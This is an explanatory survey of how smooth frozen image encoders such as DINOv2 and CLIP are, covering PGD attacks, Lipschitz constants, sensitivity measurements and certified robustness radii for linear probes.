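# Encoder smoothness and the adversarial robustness of classifiers built on frozen representations

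## Frozen encoders, linear probes and small adversarial perturbations

Many image classifiers consist of a large pretrained neural network with a small linear classifier on top. The large network, or encoder, turns an image into a vector, and the linear classifier assigns a label to that vector. People who build such a classifier usually download the encoder, keep its weights fixed and train only the linear layer, which takes little data and computing. The resulting classifier inherits the encoder's faults. If a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the encoder's output greatly, an attacker may be able to use it to cause a wrong label. Here, an encoder is called smooth if small changes in its input can produce only small changes in its output. Researchers have measured how smooth trained encoders are and have tried to build smoother ones without making them less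 useful.

### Encoders and linear probes

The encoder g maps an image x to a vector g(x), the representation of x. Many papers call this vector an embedding or a feature vector, and call the encoder a backbone. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each of the three colour channels of each pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. DINOv2 ViT-S/14, a small encoder that Meta trained on images without labels, can reduce that list to 384 numbers. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches (here 14 pixels wide) and computes one vector for each patch and one more, the class token, for the whole image.

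An encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while someone trains a classifier on its output. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, a matrix W with one row per class:

f(x) = W g(x)

The inner product of each row of W with the representation gives the score for one class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Most probes also add a constant to each score, but appending a 1 to every representation lets W include these constants, so the formula needs no separate term for them. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models for retinal images, uses this kind of probe. It trains a logistic regression on representations taken directly from each frozen encoder, with the same settings for every encoder.

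A linear probe is a good test of an encoder because it cannot make up for a poor representation. *IRIS* (2026) compares encoders on nine visual tasks, each with its own minimal head (the part of the model on top of the encoder). The heads have no hidden layers, so they have the same limitation. The encoders stay frozen because fine-tuning, or training their weights further, would change them to suit each task and make the comparison less clear.

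Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DINOv3* that a single pass of an image through a frozen encoder can serve several tasks, which saves a lot of computation on small devices. Their biggest encoder has 7 billion weights and outputs 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, needs only about 4 million weights. With that probe they classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 89.3% for the best encoder in their comparison that learned from captions. A new task requires only a new W. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) lists results for a smaller DINOv3 encoder with a separate probe for each dataset: 94.5% on dishes of food, 96.5% on breeds of pet and 99.7% on flowers, but only 55.4% on types of scene. These probes all take the same g(x) as input, so a perturbation that scrambles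 g(x) affects the input to all of them.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker computes so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the resulting images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of their first cases was a frozen encoder, a network with about a billion weights that had learned without labels from some 10 million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on its last layer without fine-tuning the network. Changes that are hard to see stopped the detector from recognising cars it had recognised before.

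Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than an adversarial change of the same size, so accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Szegedy and colleagues showed the difference on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled half of them correctly. It labeled none correctly after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

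To compare attacks, researchers fix a budget ε and allow any δ whose size is at most ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Most image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so researchers write ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every channel of every pixel by up to 8.

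The two norms give very different figures for the same perturbation. If an image consists of d numbers, then

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

and the right-hand side is reached when every number changes by the full amount. The table gives the largest ℓ2 length that fits within three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Colour image | d | √d | 1/255 | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.52 | 4.56 | 12.2 |
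| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.7 |

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) uses the same conversion, equating one grey level at ImageNet resolution with an ℓ2 length of about 1.52. If the attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly, each value changes by more than two grey levels on a 32 × 32 image, but by a third of a level on a 224 × 224 image. The attacker could instead put the whole budget into one channel of one pixel and shift it by half its range, which no ordinary ℓ∞ budget would permit. Robustness under one norm therefore does not convert directly into robustness under the other.

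### The attacker and PGD

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. For frozen encoders, the white-box assumption is often at least partly realistic, because anyone can download the encoder even when the classifier's owner keeps W private.

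The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the definition of a worst case. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes J as large as possible. No efficient method finds the exact maximum for a deep network, so PGD climbs towards it in small steps:

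xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) )

The gradient ∇J gives, for every number in the image, the direction of change that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack moves every number by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and implementations also keep the result within the valid pixel range. After tens of repetitions, the attacker has a candidate adversarial image and can restart from another random point within the budget to look for a better one.

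Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that it ended at very similar losses each time. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is good evidence about typical networks, but PGD may still miss rare perturbations. Its success on an image proves that the classifier is fragile there, though its failure doesn't rule out an adversarial perturbation. A classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images it gets right after an attack, is therefore an upper estimate of its accuracy under worst-case perturbations. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right on unaltered images.

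### The Lipschitz constant

PGD tests particular images. To speak about the encoder itself, one needs a limit on how far any perturbation can move a representation. The distance ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ is the displacement that δ causes, and the Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

L is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used this constant to explain why deep networks have adversarial examples.

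The function g(x) = x², for x between 0 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and x + y is at most 2, the function never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 2, and it comes arbitrarily close to that factor near x = 1. Around x = 0.1, however, it multiplies small distances by only about 0.2. A global constant can thus be far larger than necessary for most inputs, and much work on encoders uses local constants, which cover only the inputs near a given image.

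The Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used for the input and the output. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) write it with a subscript for each in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The choice of norm makes a large difference for images. On a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 12.2, so for an encoder with L = 1 in ℓ2, the inequality allows the representation to move by up to 12.2. Whether such a displacement changes the label depends on how far the representation lies from the probe's decision boundary.

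"Smooth" here always means having a small Lipschitz constant, at least near the data. Elsewhere in mathematics it means having derivatives of every order, which is a different property. For example, sin(1000x) has derivatives of every order but a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, while |x| has no derivative at zero but a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### A frozen encoder under attack

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked DINOv2 ViT-S/14 on four tasks. They used the heads Meta released with the encoder where available and trained lightweight linear heads for the other tasks. The ℓ∞ budget was 3/255. PGD took 50 steps of about a quarter of a grey level each, enough to cross the permitted range several times.

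| Task and measure | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.89% | 0.00% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 79.26% | 10.50% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | 84.46% | 0.46% |

No test image was still classified correctly after perturbation. Belousov and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each task, so the table does not describe a single altered image that causes errors on all four tasks. For classification, they also assumed that the attacker had the weights of both the encoder and the head. We therefore can't tell from this result alone how much of the failure came from the encoder and how much from an attack aimed precisely at the probe's boundaries.

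Their retrieval result suggests that the encoder itself is vulnerable, because retrieval ranks images by the similarity of their representations and needs no trained head. The attack only pushed g(x + δ) away from g(x). Precision also fell to 0.46% under PGD for the larger versions of DINOv2, which have 86 million and 300 million weights.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), tested classification in this way, running PGD on DINOv2 ViT-S without using the classification head. The attack made each image's representation as dissimilar as possible to the original, while changing the pixels by a root mean square of about two and a half grey levels. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1% when the attack targeted the patch vectors, and to 7.9% when it targeted the class token alone. The same classifier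 still had 94.5% accuracy after blurring and 95.8% after JPEG compression. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) found much the same on another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with a budget of 2/255. Moving the representation without using the label succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for PGD using the correct label.

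Systems that pass the representation on to a language model lose less accuracy. PaliGemma answers questions about images using a frozen encoder. Its users have reason to leave the encoder frozen, since fine-tuning may break the match between its representations and the language model. When Belousov and colleagues attacked that encoder with PGD, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.8% on open-ended questions and from 95.9% to 82.4% on yes-or-no questions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that PGD on the images given to Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision reduced its accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and that stronger perturbations reduced it little further.

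Freezing a public encoder itself makes the classifier easier to attack, because the attacker can study the exact weights it uses. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 encoder and applied them to classifiers whose encoders had been further trained to different degrees. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the encoder frozen, 10.4% with LoRA, which fine-tunes with little compute by adding a few small matrices to the network, and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. The last figure is weak evidence about smoothness, because the attacker used the original weights and might have done far better with the fine-tuned ones.

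## How sensitive trained encoders are, and why training leaves them so

Researchers measure how far an encoder stretches distances in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same network.

### Four measures of sensitivity

The global Lipschitz constant L takes in even images of pure static that no camera would produce, while the local constant L(x, ε) covers only pairs of inputs within a distance ε of the image x. For a single point, one can use the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. A very small perturbation δ moves the representation by about J(x)δ, and the largest singular value of J(x), here σ(x), is the most that this matrix can lengthen any vector. The worst displacement at a fixed radius is

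D(x, ε) = max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

An attacker with a budget ε cares about D, and its average over a dataset is the adversarial sensitivity score. Two inequalities connect these quantities:

σ(x) ≤ L(x, ε) ≤ L  and  D(x, ε) / ε ≤ L(x, ε)

σ(x) can be larger or smaller than D(x, ε)/ε. The function 0.01 · sin(100x) has a slope of 1 at zero, so the linear estimate of its displacement at a radius of 0.1 is 0.1, but the function never moves more than 0.01 from its value at zero. The function x² has a slope of 0 at zero, so the linear estimate is 0, but the function moves by ε² at a radius of ε. The Jacobian can therefore overestimate or underestimate how far an attacker can move the representation within a finite radius.

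The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the input. Most encoders first normalise the image, which includes dividing each colour channel by a fixed standard deviation. According to *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), a network with constant L on normalised inputs has a constant of at most L divided by the smallest of these deviations on pixel inputs. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, uses deviations of 0.26 to 0.28, while another common choice is 0.5. For the same L, the bound on pixel inputs is about 1.9 times as large with CLIP's deviations as with 0.5.

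### Estimates from above and below

When layers are applied in sequence, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Twelve layers with a constant of 1.5 each give an upper bound of 1.5¹², or about 130. A network reaches this bound only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after passing through that layer, with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens.

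Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on small networks with two-dimensional inputs, so they could search for the steepest slope on a grid. Their improved bound accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of layer constants | Improved bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
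| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Grid search comes very close to the true constant here, so with ten layers the product is about 1,100 times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 36 million and the improved estimate is 5.5 million. A constant of 36 million would allow a change of one grey level across a 224 × 224 image to move the output by 55 million, so the bound is useless in practice.

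Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the Jacobian depends only on which units are on. The n hidden units can form up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Finding the pattern whose Jacobian stretches inputs the most is at least as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently in general. The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so good estimates may still be possible for particular ones.

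Lower estimates are easier to get, because any two inputs give one, namely the distance between their representations divided by the distance between the inputs. PGD can search for a pair that gives a high estimate if its loss is the distance between the representations. Random sampling is a much weaker method. In the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, very small perturbations along the Jacobian's most sensitive direction moved the representation roughly 130 to 220 times as far as perturbations of equal length in a random direction. If an encoder responded to only one direction, this ratio would be √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. At ImageNet resolution, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The measured ratios imply that a single direction accounts for between a tenth and a third of the Jacobian's total squared stretch, and random noise has almost no component along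 that direction.

The true Lipschitz constant lies between the upper and lower estimates, which can be far apart. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Scaman and Virmaux's best upper estimate was 820,000 and their best lower estimate was 108. A large upper estimate or a small lower estimate is therefore poor evidence of how robust an encoder is.

### Self-attention has no global constant

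In a vision transformer, a self-attention layer replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average of all the patches' vectors, and the weights depend on dot products between those vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each of N patches has a single number xᵢ. The layer's output for patch i is then Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ) and add up to 1. When xᵢ = 0, all the weights equal 1/N, and the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is

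a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

The variance is unbounded, so the derivative is too. With a = 1 and three patches at 0, s and −s, the derivative is (2s² + 1)/3, which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. A patch at zero attends to all the others equally, and if the others lie far apart, a tiny change in its value shifts nearly all of its attention to one of them.

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, and pixel values have a limited range. But the constant depends on that range, so it can't be computed from the weights alone, as it can for a linear layer. Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with both the size of the vectors and their number. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) found that on text, the local constant of an attention layer grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of vectors, compared with √n on inputs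 constructed to be as bad as possible. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of patches, which would raise each layer's local constant by a factor of about 1.4 if images behaved like text, or 2 at the worst-case rate.

### Measurements on trained encoders

Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the representation's actual displacement with the Jacobian's prediction in seven trained encoders, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They perturbed each image in 2,048 random directions and along its most sensitive direction. In random directions, the median perturbation at which the prediction was wrong by more than 10% in size or direction ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels. Along the most sensitive direction, the prediction failed at even smaller perturbations, below 0.1 grey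 levels for at least 90% of the images in every encoder.

Beyond that point, the response along the most sensitive direction was much smaller than the Jacobian predicted. At 1.17 grey levels, the squared displacement was 3.2% of the predicted value for DINOv2 and 0.06% for CLIP, so the Jacobian overstated the distance moved by factors of about 6 and 40, respectively. The encoders may still be vulnerable to attack, because PGD computes a new gradient at every step and can adjust when the sensitive direction changes.

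In random directions, the representation at first moved further than predicted. The squared displacement peaked at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 8 times for CLIP, and did not fall below the prediction until 4 to 20 grey levels. In four of the encoders, Szymkowiak and colleagues also tracked the speed of the representation as the image moved along a straight line. The mean squared speed rose to between 2.3 and 6.3 times its starting value at two to four grey levels, and stayed above the starting value throughout the range they measured. So these encoders were more sensitive a few grey levels away from a photograph than at the photograph itself. The displacement eventually fell below the prediction because the representation's path bent.

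The same paper indicates roughly how small a change an attack needs. The DeepFool attack treats the classifier as linear around the image and jumps to the nearest estimated decision boundary. On four ImageNet classifiers, each an encoder with a linear head, the first jump had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels and changed the label of 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. Even where the first jump was more than ten times the distance over which the linear prediction held, the median number of jumps needed to change the label was three or four.

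Much of this behaviour appears during training. With random initial weights, the linear prediction held up to a median of 13.2 grey levels for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and 6.9 for the transformer ViT-S/16. After training, it held up to only 0.12 and 0.16 respectively. Most of the change in ConvNeXt-T came during its first pass through ImageNet, which brought the figure down to 1.4. These figures measure how quickly the response stops being linear, not how strong it is. Abuduweili and Liu (2024) found in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* that the Lipschitz constant, which bounds that strength, rose during training in small networks that classify handwritten digits.

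### Freedom away from the training points

One explanation is that the training objective constrains the encoder only at the training images. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, developed this explanation for the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together without labels. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over representations, usually a Gaussian, and the decoder turns a representation back into an image. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from a representation drawn at random from the encoder's distribution and that distribution stays close to a fixed prior.

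Cemgil and colleagues built a toy version in which each image and each representation is a whole number from 1 to some maximum. The encoder is a table with one row per image, and each row is a single-peaked distribution over representations with its own centre and spread. The decoder is a table with one column per representation, and each column is a single-peaked distribution over images. Both tables wrap around at the ends. Because every row and column has its own parameters, the tables can express any relation between images and representations, much as a network of unlimited capacity could.

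They then drew a random sample of images and fitted the tables to it. Let sᵢ be the number of times image i occurs in the sample, q(j|i) the encoder's probability of representation j given image i, p(i|j) the decoder's probability of image i given j, and p(j) the prior. Up to a constant, the ELBO for the whole sample is proportional to

Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ q(j|i) · log[ p(i|j) p(j) / (sᵢ q(j|i)) ]

If image i never occurs, sᵢ = 0 and every term in its row vanishes, so training leaves the row at its random initial centre. Suppose the sample contains image 40 but not image 41. Training places image 40 near representations that decode to 40, while image 41 stays where it started, perhaps on the opposite side of the circle. Changing the input from image 40 to image 41, the smallest possible change, could then move the representation by the largest possible distance.

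The trained decoder was smooth, although the model's likelihood does not require it to be. Shuffling the decoder's columns would leave the probability of each image unchanged. The smoothness comes from the encoder's randomness, which spreads each image's probability over neighbouring representations, so the decoder has to produce roughly the same image from all of them. If every reconstruction of an image is within a distance E of the original, any two of them are within 2E of each other. The ELBO also favours wide spreads, so the neighbourhoods of different images together cover most of the representation space. The encoder's input has no such randomness, so the encoder is not made smooth in the same way. A VAE can therefore generate convincing images, which depend on the decoder, and still have a fragile encoder.

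The toy model gives the encoder more freedom than a real one has. A real encoder uses the same weights for every input, so fitting image 40 also affects what it does with image 41. The argument proves that the ELBO permits a fragile encoder, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one. It did in Cemgil and colleagues' experiments, where linear probes on an ordinary VAE encoder had 0% accuracy under PGD for all 17 facial attributes tested. As a remedy, they added a worst-case neighbour of each image to the encoder's training.

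The same reasoning applies to any loss that sums over training examples, including the usual classification loss. If training controls the encoder best near natural images, we would expect the rise in speed a few grey levels away from a photograph. That rise supports the reasoning only indirectly, because Szymkowiak and colleagues used validation images and did not compare them with training images.

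### Depth

Each added layer multiplies the upper estimate, but the true constant need not grow with depth in the same way. In Scaman and Virmaux's small networks, the product of layer constants rose ninefold between four layers and seven, while the constant from grid search stayed at about 7. All these networks learned the same target function, and a good fit only needs to be about as steep as its target.

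Abduweili and Liu found that depth had a modest effect in their digit classifiers. With 256 units per layer, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 73 for two layers, 81 for three and 98 for four. Wider networks had slightly lower constants. Among the four-layer networks, the constant fell from 102.5 with 128 units per layer to 94.5 with 512. The size of the initial weights had a much larger effect, and tripling it raised the constant of a four-layer network from 102.5 to 820. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could prove that no change of ℓ2 size up to 1 would cause an error, fell from 86.6% with two layers to 58.2% with four. Part of that drop may come from the method of proof, which tracks the range of values each unit could take and tends to overestimate it more with each layer.

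Sensitivity doesn't simply compound across a transformer's layers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated a local Lipschitz constant for each layer by sampling random noise within 8/255. The models used differential attention, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another. Deeper models had a higher average constant per layer, but later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones. These estimates are lower bounds, because random noise may miss the worst directions altogether.

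Szymkowiak and colleagues tested residual networks of 8 to 218 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Before training, the range over which the linear prediction held shrank in inverse proportion to depth. After training, it was almost the same at every depth. A deep encoder can stretch its inputs greatly, but how much it does so depends on the weights it learns.

### Invariance to chosen changes

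Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, do get some training on altered inputs, called augmentations. Typical augmentations of an image are crops, left-to-right flips, blurring and changes of colour. Contrastive learning pulls together the representations of two random augmentations of the same image and pushes apart the representations of different images. Self-distillation, the method behind DINOv2, trains the encoder to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for another augmentation of the same image.

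These objectives make the encoder insensitive, on average, to the chosen augmentations. The worst-case direction for a pixel change depends on the image and the encoder's current weights, and random augmentations almost never change the image in that direction. The encoder can therefore have a representation that moves a long way under such a change, with almost no increase in the loss.

Control tests by Belousov and colleagues on DINOv2 fit this account. Their classifier was 94.9% accurate on clean images, 94.8% on images flipped left to right and 94.4% on images with the colour removed. DINOv2's training includes both changes as augmentations. Accuracy dropped to 83.4% on upside-down images and 82.6% on rotated ones, changes that are not among DINOv2's augmentations. All four changes alter the pixels far more than the PGD attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The comparison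 doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because upside-down photographs are also rare in ordinary data.

Augmentations can't be the whole cause, since the supervised encoders in Szymkowiak and colleagues' comparison behaved much like the self-supervised ones. They are better seen as a partial remedy that misses worst-case changes. CLIP, whose only augmentation was a random crop, had the shortest linear range of the seven encoders, and DINOv2, which used heavier augmentations, had the longest. But the two also differ in data, objective and normalisation, so this is weak evidence at most that augmentation lengthens the linear range.

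### Predictive but brittle features

The explanations so far are about why training fails to prevent sensitivity. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces it. In their view, images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and a network has to amplify them to reach high accuracy. An attacker can then alter these patterns with a small change to the image.

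To support this, they took training images, perturbed each one until an ordinary classifier assigned it to some other class, and relabelled it with that wrong class. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone, and its accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs was far above chance. The training labels looked wrong to a person, so the new classifier must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

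If this is right, an encoder's clean accuracy depends partly on a high stretch factor in some directions, and making the encoder smoother should reduce that accuracy. Under the first explanation, smoothing need not reduce accuracy, because an encoder could become smooth between the training points without performing worse on them.

Later work narrowed the claim. In a published 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit plain errors in the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that brittle features useful in supervised learning were of little use in contrastive learning, masked-image reconstruction and diffusion models. This weakens the account for self-supervised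 encoders in particular, although such encoders might have brittle features of their own.

In a related test, Szymkowiak and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. With true labels, the response to random perturbations rose clearly above the linear prediction for 85% of test images. With shuffled labels, this happened for none of them, and the linear prediction held over a range 2.5 times as long. The regularities that a network learns from its labels thus affect how it responds to noise, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would suggest. However, the test used random directions, while Ilyas and colleagues' claim is about adversarial ones.

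### Encoder size

If sensitivity came from too little data or capacity, larger encoders should be smoother. The available results conflict with one another, largely because researchers measured different things. The table shows the results of attacks on three sizes of DINOv2, with 22, 86 and about 300 million weights.

| Measure under attack | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval, no defence | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
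| Image retrieval, with dithering | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.9% |
| Detecting defective products, with a defence | 76.2% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Locating the defects, with a defence | 64.4% | 51.3% | 46.1% |

The retrieval figures come from Belousov and colleagues, who used the Structure Invariant Attack of Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), which optimises the perturbation to survive changes to the image, with a budget of 3/255. Without a defence, all three encoders failed almost completely, as they had under PGD, so the small differences between them mean little. The dithering defence reduces each colour channel to three levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Larger encoders did better with this defence, but they also did better on dithered clean images, and the attacker didn't know about the dithering. Their advantage may reflect tolerance of coarse images more than smoothness.

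The defect figures come from Khan and Krawczyk's *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026). Their detector compares each patch of a product photograph with patches from four photographs of flawless products and flags those without a close match. The detection score measures how well it ranks defective images above normal ones, and guessing gives 50%. They added a defence that shifts the image by a few pixels and corrects the representations with a small extra network, then attacked the defended detector with PGD at 8/255. The smallest encoder was the most robust. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger encoders amplify small changes more because they have more layers, but they did not measure the displacement. The defence may also suit the smallest encoder better, since they kept most of the defence's settings the same for all three sizes.

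*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across many models, the share of successful attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. These attacks were random perturbations, masks, pasted objects, and two collections of corrupted and stylised images. None of them uses the encoder's gradients to find a worst case, so the trend doesn't show that larger encoders have smaller Lipschitz constants.

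Larger encoders are not always more robust, even to changes that no attacker has optimised. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much representations change under ordinary edits such as JPEG compression. Larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones, while DINOv2 showed a different pattern, which the paper attributes to the difference in pretraining. None of these comparisons settles whether size helps against worst-case changes. That would require running the same displacement attack on undefended encoders of each size, trained on the same data, and comparing the displacements relative to the typical distance between representations.

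## How a bound on the encoder becomes a bound on the probe

Perturbing an input changes the predicted label only if it moves the representation across one of the probe's decision boundaries. For a linear probe, the distance to each boundary has a simple formula. Dividing the distance to the nearest boundary by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a perturbation size below which the prediction can't change.

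### The derivation

Suppose the probe predicts class y for an image x, and let j be any other class. If w_y and w_j are the rows of W for these two classes, the gap between their scores is

f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · g(x)

Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the gap by (w_y − w_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the size of the change is at most

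‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · L · ‖δ‖₂

The last step is the definition of L. Class j can't overtake class y while this quantity is smaller than the gap. The same holds for every rival class, so the label stays the same whenever

‖δ‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / (L · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂)

The right-hand side is a certified radius for x.

Suppose the gap is 2 and the two rows are 0.8 apart. Dividing 2 by 0.8 gives 2.5, the distance in representation space from g(x) to the boundary between the two classes. If L = 5, the certified radius is 2.5/5 = 0.5. If L = 50, it is 0.05. On a 224 × 224 image, a radius of 0.05 allows every pixel value to change by about a thirtieth of a grey level.

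The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. If a third class scores 3 lower than class y but its row is 2 away from w_y, its boundary is only 1.5 away, and the radius for L = 5 falls to 0.3. The margin is the smallest of these boundary distances, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L. Most probes also add constants to the scores, which affect the gap but don't change when the input is perturbed. If W includes these constants through an appended 1, the row distance can omit their column.

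This formula predates most work on frozen encoders. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave it for the last layer of a network trained as a whole. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) had already proved a more general version, which uses the steepest slope of the difference between two scores and is exact for a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels.

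One can also treat the encoder and probe as a single function from images to scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius for this function as the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the function's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. That constant is at most L times the largest singular value of W. If this product is the only available estimate of the constant, the formula with row distances gives a radius at least as large, because the distance between two rows is at most √2 times the largest singular value.

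Bounding each score separately can give a much smaller radius. Suppose the two rows in the example each have length 5 but are only 0.8 apart. Separate bounds allow one score to fall by 5L‖δ‖₂ while the other rises by the same amount, so the radius for L = 5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.04. This is too pessimistic because the rows are so similar that a perturbation that raises one score usually raises the other too. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from separate bounds and then tightens them by bounding the difference directly.

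### Other kinds of head

The argument also works for heads other than linear probes, provided the head's robustness is known. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state the general form in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Suppose a head gives the same label to every representation within a distance m of g(x), and the encoder stretches distances from x by at most a factor of L. Any input within m/L of x then has a representation within m of g(x), so it gets the same label. The theorem holds for any head and any measures of distance, and Khan and colleagues call it "somewhat trivial".

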